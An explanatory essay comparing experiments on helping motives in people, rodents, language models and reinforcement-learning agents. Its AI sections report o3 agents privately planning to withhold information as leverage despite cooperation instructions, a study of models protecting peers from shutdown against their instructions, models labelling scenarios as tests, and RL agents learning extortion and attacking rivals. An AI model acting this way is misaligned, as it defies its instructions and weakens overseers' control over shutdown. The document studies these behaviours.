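Experimenters can sometimes distinguish between motives for helping by changing the situation so that each motive leads to a different choice. Psychologists have done this with people since at least the early 1980s, and other researchers have tried similar methods on rodents and language models.

### The chance to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing the empathy-altruism hypothesis, a claim about psychological altruism. It holds that empathic concern, a feeling of sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, makes people want to help that person for the person's own sake. Batson and Shaw defend it in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991).

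An old rival explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell a story in which Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and explained that this relieved both the beggar's distress and his own at seeing it. However, if Hobbes had only wanted to relieve his own distress, he could have walked away without helping.

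Batson and colleagues tested this idea in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Forty-four female students each watched another young woman appear to receive electric shocks, and could then offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. The researchers varied empathy by telling each student that the victim's values and interests were either very similar to her own or very different.

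A student who only wants to stop feeling upset should leave if leaving is easy, but one who wants the victim's pain to stop should help about as often whether leaving is easy or hard, because leaving wouldn't end that pain.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Victim dissimilar (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Victim similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

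Each cell contains only 11 students, but the difference in the first row is large, and the second row shows no such difference. A second experiment, which varied empathy differently, produced much the same pattern. Low-empathy students apparently helped mainly to avoid watching the shocks, while high-empathy students had some other reason.

That reason might still have been selfish. A student who feels for the victim may expect to be troubled by memories of her even after leaving the room. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those with high empathy were still willing to help.

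Batson's group also tested whether empathic people help in order to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, or to share the other person's joy. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article from Batson's side of the debate, describes the general method. Experimenters vary whether helping is the best way to reach a particular selfish goal, and check whether people with high empathy help less when it isn't. In most of these experiments, people with high empathy did not help less.

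### Feeling at one with the victim

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues criticised this strategy of ruling out one selfish motive at a time. A student might help to avoid guilt in one experiment and to relieve sadness in another, so no single experiment would detect both motives. The researchers also proposed another explanation, which they called oneness, in which taking the perspective of someone close to us leads us to see part of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves.

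In the first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathic concern and their oneness with the person. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and to say how readily they would use the word "we".

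Oneness predicted help much better than empathic concern did. Before the researchers accounted for oneness, each extra point of empathic concern went with 0.62 more points of help, on a scale that ran to 8.3. After they did, the figure was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Two further studies added situations in which a friend or relative had died and left two children, and in which someone needed to find a telephone. In all five tests, oneness predicted help, while empathic concern no longer reliably did once the researchers accounted for oneness.

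Cialdini and colleagues write that this "eliminated" the effect of empathic concern, which is too strong, because the estimated effect stayed positive in all five tests. In the first test with the orphaned children, it fell only by about half, from 0.72 to 0.37, and the statistical uncertainty was wide enough to include the original figure. The help was also imaginary. Ticking a box that offers your brother a room requires no sacrifice, whereas Batson's students believed they were about to receive shocks. Batson's group replied the same year with experiments on empathy for a stranger, in which measures of self-other overlap did not account for the extra help.

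It's also doubtful that a feeling of oneness makes help selfish. Cialdini and colleagues stress that helpers don't confuse their own bodies with the other person's. A woman who takes in her evicted sister knows that her sister is the one who needs a bed. If she wants to help for her sister's own sake, she is a psychological altruist, and the feeling of "we" caused her to care. Cialdini and colleagues add that people feel at one with those who are likely to share their genes, so helping them can be "selfish". But this is selfishness in the biological sense, and it doesn't settle what the helper ultimately wants.

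Oneness may explain whom people care about, since people feel empathy more easily for friends than for strangers. Batson's results remain good evidence that people sometimes help for a reason other than relieving their own distress. They don't rule out every selfish motive, and probably no finite series of experiments could.

### Rats that free a companion

An experimenter can also offer a rat an easier way to get what it might selfishly want. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow plastic tube that only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube regularly, compared with 5 of 40 rats in control conditions, such as an empty tube or one holding a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, rats opened both tubes and usually left some chocolate for the other rat.

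*Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes many later variants. Some researchers trap the companion in water, which rats dislike. One group found that mice will chew through a paper lid to free another mouse.

Critics objected that the free rat may just want company. Charron and colleagues cite behavioural and neural evidence that rodents find social contact rewarding, so freeing a cagemate also brings the free rat a reward. Ben-Ami Bartal's team had tried a version in which the trapped rat came out into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening the door. But Alan Silberberg and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that these rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. In their own experiment, rats that began with the separated version showed little sign of learning to free the other animal. In 2020, however, Stewart Cox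 and Carmela Reichel reported that rats learned to release a soaked cagemate into a dry area that the rescuers couldn't enter.

In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, a sedative that reduces anxiety. The treated rats mostly stopped freeing their companions but still opened the tube when it held chocolate, so the drug had not made them too drowsy to work the door. A desire for company would not easily explain this result either, since a calm rat should still enjoy company unless the drug also makes companions less attractive.

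The drug result suggests instead that a rat has to become upset before it helps. This fits with concern for the companion, but also with Hobbes's explanation, because a rat can end its own distress by ending the other's. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Batson's, giving the free rat a dark compartment to retreat to. All but one of the rats that could retreat still learned to free the companion, but they took longer to do it than rats that could not. Evidently, rats don't help only because they can't escape. They may have taken longer because escape relieved some of their distress, or just because rats like the dark and spent less time near the door.

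Researchers have also measured how much a rat will give up to spare another rat a shock. Charron and colleagues describe an experiment in which one lever gave a rat a sugar pellet and shocked its neighbour, while another gave only the pellet. Rats shifted towards the harmless lever, but this preference weakened when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave one. Rats would behave this way if they cared a little about the neighbour and a lot about sugar, but also if they found the neighbour's squeals unpleasant.

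In February 2025, the journal *Science* published studies of how mice treat an unconscious companion, including one from Li Zhang's laboratory at the University of Southern California and another from Weizhe Hong's at the University of California, Los Angeles. Mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised mouse, then often turned to its mouth and tongue. Zhang's team saw mice pull the tongue out, which widened the airway, and remove an object that the researchers had put in the mouth. Mice treated this way woke up sooner. Mice did this more to familiar animals than to strangers, and stopped when the companion began to move.

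An unconscious mouse offers little company and makes no sounds of distress, so the simplest objections to the rat experiments apply less well here. But the mice may not be trying to revive their companion. They might investigate anything strange about a familiar animal, and tugging its tongue would wake it whatever their reason. Removing objects looks more purposeful. Evidence of intention would be stronger if mice worked harder to remove an object that blocked the airway than one that did not.

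### When helping costs nothing

A language model that fails to help may be unwilling, or it may not have worked out how. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these possibilities in a setting where models were instructed to help and lost nothing by doing so.

Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public list showed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Senders lost nothing, because they kept the pieces they sent. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate with the others. The ceiling was about 204 tasks, the number completed by a simple program that always asked, sent and submitted.

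OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the necessary requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a model that still did badly was presumably withholding information. When the system instead answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so poor results were presumably due to a lack of ability.

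| Tasks completed, as a share of the ceiling | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to cooperate but unskilled at it. It answered well when the system made the requests, but failed when it had to make them itself. By contrast, o3 was capable but unwilling. It could do the work almost perfectly when it received information, but it didn't pass information on.

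The figures for o3-mini show that the method is less clean than this. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests truthfully. Its output fell by two-thirds when the requests were automated, although given that rate it should have risen or at worst stayed the same. Perhaps the agents could not keep up with the number of requests, or perhaps they shared more readily when they were asking for things themselves. In either case, a low score in that column doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

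Yadav and colleagues also read the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes, but in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Bargaining wasn't useful under the rules, because the other agents had no reason to refuse a request.

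A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of what a task paid, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure raised output by 83%. The effect of the bonus suggests that o3 had withheld information because sending it earned no return, rather than to make the others fail. This is strange because the others were nine copies of o3, and it had been instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The result is evidence against the idea that copies will cooperate automatically.

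The question in the paper's title remains open. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its performance. However, they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a strong positive or negative correlation, and all eight date from 2025 or earlier.

### Favours when time runs short

Experiments in which helping requires no sacrifice show whether an agent will cooperate at all, but not how much it will give up for others. Imaginary dollars are a poor measure of that. Turns are better, because an agent that uses a turn to help someone else has one fewer for its own work.

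In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in the same software project. Some tasks required a change to a file that belonged to the other agent. The agents shared no reward and had no instructions to help each other. With 15 turns per task, the owner of the file made the change in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4 turns, although the owners still completed 98% of their own tasks.

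To test whether four turns were too few to do both jobs, Choudhury and colleagues kept the limit but told the owner to help where possible. The rate rose to 87%. So the agents could have helped within the limit, but without an instruction they put their own task first.

People also help less under pressure. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. This difference doesn't show that the students who stopped didn't care about the man. Similarly, the agents' favours may reflect a weak concern for the other agent that gives way under pressure, but they may equally reflect a habit of completing any request in view once the assigned work is safe. The agent experiment used one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs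 per condition, so other models may behave differently.

### Care or calculation

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown, even when nobody has asked them to and it goes against their instructions. A model might do this because it values the other model's survival, because it expects the other model to be useful, or because it is imitating the loyalty in human stories.

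Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, offer a way to tell other-regarding from instrumental cooperation without relying on a model's own explanation. They ask which kind occurred in the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents risked their own scores for the group. If a copy's reward conflicts with an agent's own, the agent should go on helping the copy if it cares about its group, but stop if it was helping only because copies share its goals.

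The experiments take place in a simulated economy. A model has a balance of credits, pays 10 credits of upkeep each round, and is shut down permanently if its balance falls below zero. Each round it chooses a package of work that determines what it and a second model will do and earn. One package might pay it a single credit, enough to keep it running, while another pays it nothing and gives the second model 100.

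A model that picks the second package might care about the other model or expect to benefit later. The researchers therefore change one thing at a time.

| What changes | If cooperation is instrumental | If the model cares about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Future partners will see the model's choices | It should cooperate more | It should cooperate as before |
| The partner gains more enjoyable work, not credits | It has little reason to give anything up | It may still give something up |
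| The partner sounds closer to the model but is no more useful | It should cooperate as before | It may cooperate more |

The second row depends on the odd finding that models have favourite tasks and will give up some credits to do them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tends to choose routine data labelling over tutoring. A partner could later spend credits it was given on something that benefits the giver, but it can't use an hour of pleasant work that way.

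For the third row, the researchers told the model that its partner would start with a copy of its entire current memory. They called this partner either the model's "continuation" or its "fork" and changed nothing else in the description. Other partners had different weights (the internal numbers fixed in training), similar goals, similar abilities, or a habit of spending spare credits on video games.

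Each comparison rests on an assumption. For instance, if models cooperate more in public, this shows instrumental reasoning only if publicity doesn't also make them care more. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several comparisons. They also point out that some results are uninformative. A model that treats "fork" and "continuation" alike might care about both equally or about neither.

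### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1

When its choices were private, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much as a credit for itself, and a credit for other partners less. It often accepted its own shutdown if this brought its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for any other partner, including a fork.

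Making its choices public led GPT-5.6 Sol to give other models more credits and more of their favourite tasks. It did not become more willing to accept shutdown or to protect its partner from being shut down. Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model is other-regarding towards partners it sees as close to itself and mainly instrumental towards the rest. They found a broadly similar mixture in GLM 5.3, an openly available Chinese model, which also gave some weight to keeping any partner running.

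Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to keep a partner running, and took less appealing work so a partner could have better work. Publicity made little difference to its behaviour. The main exception to its cooperation was that it was more willing to let a partner shut down when that partner spent its credits on video games.

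The two models also reacted differently when the prompt said that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and measure success by a model's average earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly took the credits on offer in the current round. Fable began to favour its continuation and its fork over other models. This would make sense if it reasoned that its copies choose as it does and that all of them would earn more by being generous to each other. So Fable can cooperate strategically, but it seems to do so mainly when the prompt sets earnings as the goal.

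Perrault and Wilder attribute most of Fable's cooperation to non-instrumental reasons. That seems right, but cooperation can be non-instrumental without being motivated by care for others. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, several models contributed to a common pool even when this benefited no one, apparently out of habit. Fable's response to the video-game player shows that its cooperation isn't entirely automatic, but a model that had learned to play a considerate character and to disapprove of waste would make the same choices.

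Interpreting GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour raises the same problem as oneness. Accepting shutdown for its continuation's benefit is a sacrifice if the model treats the continuation as another agent, but self-interested if it treats the continuation as its own future, like going to sleep in order to wake up better off. The contrast with the fork shows that the word "continuation" mattered, but not which of these ideas it triggered. Cialdini's students at least had separate bodies, whereas with copies it may be unclear even in principle where self-interest ends.

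The models' written reasoning did not settle what motivated them. The researchers checked how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive, such as reputation. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change did. For GPT-5.6 Sol they could read only summaries, and in several settings much or nearly all of the change came from responses whose summaries did not mention the motive. GLM 5.3 called the situation a test or simulation in 19% of sampled responses without being told that it was one. Even when told, it did so in only 46%, so the absence of such a mention does not show that the model believes the scenario is real.

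Perrault and Wilder report that current models do not have stable dispositions in this area, and that reframing the task or the model's role can change its behaviour dramatically. The simulation is also artificial, and it isn't clear what, if anything, models want. Perrault and Wilder therefore present the results mainly as a demonstration of a method for later models. They expect developers to train those models for longer independent work, and the models may behave more consistently.

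### Changing generosity from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly and see how its choices change. Zhang and colleagues did this with the small Llama model that gave away 46% of an imaginary budget.

Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that express each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A feature is a direction in the space of possible lists and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

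The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and compared its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They kept the features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs, which varied in their sums and wording. They then selected the 2,048 features with the strongest association, or 0.024% of the total.

A difference in activity might only be a by-product of reading the word "generous". To test whether the features affected the gift, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of one group of a few hundred features that were relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of features that the researchers had not classified reduced it by only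 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the first group helps cause the model's answer.

The researchers then combined the generous-selfish differences into one direction, f, for each layer. While the model read a neutral prompt, they changed its internal state h to

h + αf.

A positive α pushes the state towards the generous pattern and a negative α towards the selfish one. The directions also worked in games that the researchers had not used to derive them. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't simply making every number larger.

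These features cause giving, but a cause of giving isn't necessarily a motive. Midazolam changes whether a rat frees its trapped companion, but the drug doesn't contain a desire to leave the companion there. Wanting another's good means choosing whatever action would bring it about and holding back when an action would not. The experiments show that the features change how much the model says it will give, but not that they make its choices depend on what happens to the recipient.

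Some of the results suggest that the features have more to do with even splits than with concern for the other player. In the dictator game, positive steering moved gifts towards half the money. As a responder in the ultimatum game, the steered model demanded larger offers. A player who cared more about the proposer should accept smaller ones, since a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. Some of the features also promoted words such as "split" and "equal". The trust game is ambiguous too, because a selfish investor who expects a good return also sends more.

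Another possibility is that the features represent the role of a generous person, since the researchers found them using prompts that told the model what kind of decision maker to be. Activating them would then resemble secretly adding the word "generous" to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels for the features are descriptive, and that the features may be only part of what produces the choices.

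Two further tests would help show whether the features act as a motive. One is to have the steered model divide 100 coins between two empty boxes. If it moves towards 50 there as well, the features concern equal division and have little to do with people. The other is to tell the model that the recipient will never receive the money, or that a smaller transfer would do the recipient more good. If it still gave more under positive steering, it would be following a pattern of generosity regardless of whether this helped the recipient. If it gave less, the features would be acting partly as a motive.

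## Reinforcement-learning agents trained to cooperate

Some artificial agents learn entirely through reinforcement learning. They begin by acting at random, whereas a language model has been trained on many human accounts of fairness before it plays its first game. Researchers choose the reward, so they know what the training favoured, which is much harder to establish for a chimpanzee or a chatbot.

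### How selfish learners come to defect

Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. At first, each cooperates at random half the time. Cooperating then earns an average of 1.5 per round and defecting earns 3, so training makes both agents defect more often. Cooperating would earn more in the long run if the partner reciprocated, but a partner that acts at random doesn't. By the time either agent could learn to reciprocate, the other rarely cooperates.

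In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) use the term "naive learners" for agents that treat each other as fixed parts of the environment, even though both are learning. In their experiments, pairs of naive learners earned almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

Outside such games, cooperating is rarely a single move. A fishing crew that wants to spare the stock has to learn where, when and how much to fish. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a game in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour over many steps. To test whether a game qualifies, they had cooperative and defecting agents play each other and recorded what each earned. Two cooperators must earn more than two defectors, but each agent must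 still have a reason to defect, out of either greed or fear.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired little when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. They fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer, because the shooter could then collect apples alone.

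In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fired at their rivals more often. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Agents with larger networks hunted together more in this game. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. If so, greater ability helps an agent learn whichever profitable behaviour is harder, whether or not that behaviour is cooperative.

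### Rewards that depend on others

One way to get agents to cooperate is to change their reward, most simply by giving every agent the group's total reward. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested this in a bargaining game in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Agents trained this way did well with each other, but they did not learn to retaliate when selfish agents exploited them.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead used Fehr and Schmidt's inequality model, described earlier for two players. In a group of N players, player i, who earns rᵢ, has a utility of

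Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players j. As before, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player's utilities become

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3 | 0 − 5α |
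| First defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first does better by cooperating when 3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, so it does better by defecting regardless of guilt. When both players have β above 0.4, mutual cooperation is therefore stable, but so is mutual defection.

Which outcome the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), cooperating is better if the chance that the other player cooperates is above 1/2. If α is 1 instead, that chance must exceed 6/7, because an envious player suffers more when a defector takes advantage of her.

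In games with many steps, players earn rewards at different times, so an agent that has just eaten an apple would briefly seem better off than the others even if it had earned little before. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is far below 0.4, but the two aren't comparable because a running total counts the same apple at many steps. If 95% of the total carried over at each step, an apple that put an agent ahead of everyone else would count 20 times. The agent would lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, the apple's full value.

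In one study, groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have picked bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

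| | Agents with guilt | Agents with envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement; two of the five did most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that clearing waste gives the others more apples and so reduces its lead over them. Envy doesn't make an agent more inclined to clean. In Harvest, an envious agent fines those that pick too many apples, and they learn to pick fewer. The fines that produced this cooperation used up a large share of what the group earned. They resemble the costly punishment in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games.

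These rewards also help because they arrive early. When a selfish agent strips a patch of apples, the resulting loss comes much later, and the agent has little chance of connecting it to its cause. Guilt makes the agent lose points immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy, its benefit disappeared.

In a simplified dictator game, guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to another agent, although this could only lower their own score. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by it. A dislike of inequality can lead to either behavior, because making the poorer player richer or the richer player poorer narrows the gap between them. An experimenter who saw only the first game might call the agents altruistic, even though their concern is with that gap.

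Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and a group cooperated only if it had many of them. Rewarding an agent for equal outcomes also does not guarantee that it will pursue them once training ends. It might instead have learned a habit of cleaning that it would keep up even in an empty orchard. The agents could see everyone's running totals, so researchers could test this by falsifying the totals and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed.

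### Shaping how a partner learns

A second approach leaves the rewards selfish but has each agent account for the others' learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" can be any other player. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the internal numbers that determine how two agents behave, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the reward the first agent can expect. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

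V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next step of learning will make. The partner learns from what it earns, which depends on the first agent's behaviour, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. An agent that always defects teaches its partner to defect. One that answers cooperation with cooperation makes cooperating pay, and the partner learns to do more of it.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for naive learners.

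| | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent with a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The naive learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, but the LOLA agent takes the larger share. This is a mild form of extortion, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionist cooperates just often enough that its partner does best by cooperating, but keeps more of the gains for itself. M-FOS, a shaping method from 2022, needs no explicit model of the partner. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained with it discovered extortion on their own. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one trained language model left its partner with even less than it would have received from mutual defection.

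LOLA has two practical weaknesses. It needs the partner's parameters, which a stranger would not normally reveal. In a game where two agents do best by collecting only coins of their own colour, LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's parameters from its behaviour. *COLA* (2022) also points out that a LOLA agent assumes its partner learns without anticipating how other agents learn, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

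Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, is simpler. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term:

own advantage now + w × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now),

where w is a positive constant and older advantages count for less. Suppose w is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 1 and gains its partner 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes this favour more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −4 and the favour becomes less likely. The agent thus learns to help partners when things have gone well for it and to hurt them when things have gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat.

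In the bargaining game, these agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a player that always demanded as much as possible. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's rule contains the same kind of term. However, the training estimates the partner's advantage from the partner's rewards, which a real negotiator would seldom know. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) instead gives each agent a model that predicts how its partner will respond to each of the agent's possible actions.

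### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train agents to cooperate without special learning rules. The agents are sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything so far, as language models do with text. Such a model can adapt to its partner during a game while its parameters stay fixed.

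The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves. Under these conditions, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

To find out why, the researchers recreated the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and switch to the best reply during the game. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because a player that always adapts to its partner can be led into cooperating on unfavourable terms. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during their games, and further training strengthened this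 shift.

Two variations of the experiment support this explanation. When the researchers told the agents which partner they faced, both agents ended up defecting. An agent that knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so the partner has no adaptation to exploit. Agents also defected when they trained only with another learner and so never met a variety of strategies.

This is some of the clearest evidence that cooperation can arise without any concern for the partner, since each agent tries to exploit the other at every stage. It is less clear whether the method will work for more capable agents, as Weis and colleagues suggest it could. They tested it only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with games of 100 rounds, which they considered long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end. A model that kept track of the rounds could defect in the last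 one, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's games.

### Widening another's options

An agent trained to help others often has no information about their goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train an agent to give others more choice, which doesn't require that information. The agent learns to choose actions that increase the number of states another agent can reach in future. A state is one possible arrangement of the game, including each agent's position.

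An agent can help another by increasing the number of positions the other can reach. Suppose the other agent is shut in a room with 10 squares, and the corridor outside has 30 more. Opening the door raises the number of positions it can reach from 10 to 40, so the helper opens it, whether the other agent wants to fetch an apple or just leave. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this idea in three environments in which one agent could succeed only with another's help.

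The method doesn't require guessing at goals, but more options aren't always better. A parent who closes a stair gate protects a toddler by reducing the number of places the toddler can reach. Counting states also ignores their value, so 30 squares of empty corridor count for more than a single square with food. In a game like Gathering, the ability to fire a beam gives an agent more options, so a helper that followed this rule strictly would arm the agent it was helping.

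Franzmeyer and colleagues call their agent altruistic. It responds to another agent's situation, which a shaping agent does only for its own benefit. But if training rewards their agent only for increasing the other's options, it never has to choose between the other's good and its own, so it cannot sacrifice anything by helping.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may cooperate only because they have learned each other's habits. Melting Pot, a collection of test games, checks for this by mixing trained agents with unfamiliar ones. The original version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. Developers may train their agents in the game, but not with the partners used in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents' growing familiarity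 with each other for progress.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in one of these games, Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents share six patches of apples that can die out. Five of the agents were copies of the trained agent, and two were unfamiliar exploiters that picked apples greedily. The score is the average amount the five copies collected, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a baseline agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. Its agents kept more patches alive for longer.

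The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Five of the seven players were copies of each other, so the result shows that a team of copies can manage a resource well while two strangers raid it. This is harder than managing the resource alone but easier than cooperating with the strangers. Because the score counts only what the copies collect, an agent could score well without helping the strangers.

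*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested an agent that infers what its partner is trying to do, even when the partner is out of sight. In a two-player mining game from Melting Pot, the agent outperformed the other methods tested when paired with three standard programs it had not trained with. It also did best in two cooking games. These games reward players for working together, so the results are evidence that the agent can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner, but little evidence of what it would do if it could gain by letting that partner down.

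Most teams lack the computing power to test many agents in many games, so Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *SocialJax*, a faster set of sequential social dilemmas. To check that each game is a dilemma, they plot what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting for every possible number of other cooperators.

### Mice and artificial agents

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) directly compared coordination in animals and machines. They trained pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents on similar tasks.

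A transparent divider with holes in it separated two mice. Each mouse had a port to poke with its nose and a water spout. Both got water if they poked within a set time of each other, and neither did if only one poked. The researchers shortened the time from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75. After training, 76% of pairs coordinated more often than chance would predict. The mice had learned to approach the divider, wait for their partner and interact with it before poking.

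The mice might instead have learned to poke at regular intervals after drinking. To test this, the researchers put an opaque divider between them, and coordination fell. Coordination also fell to chance level when each mouse could get water by poking alone, so they weren't just copying each other for no reward.

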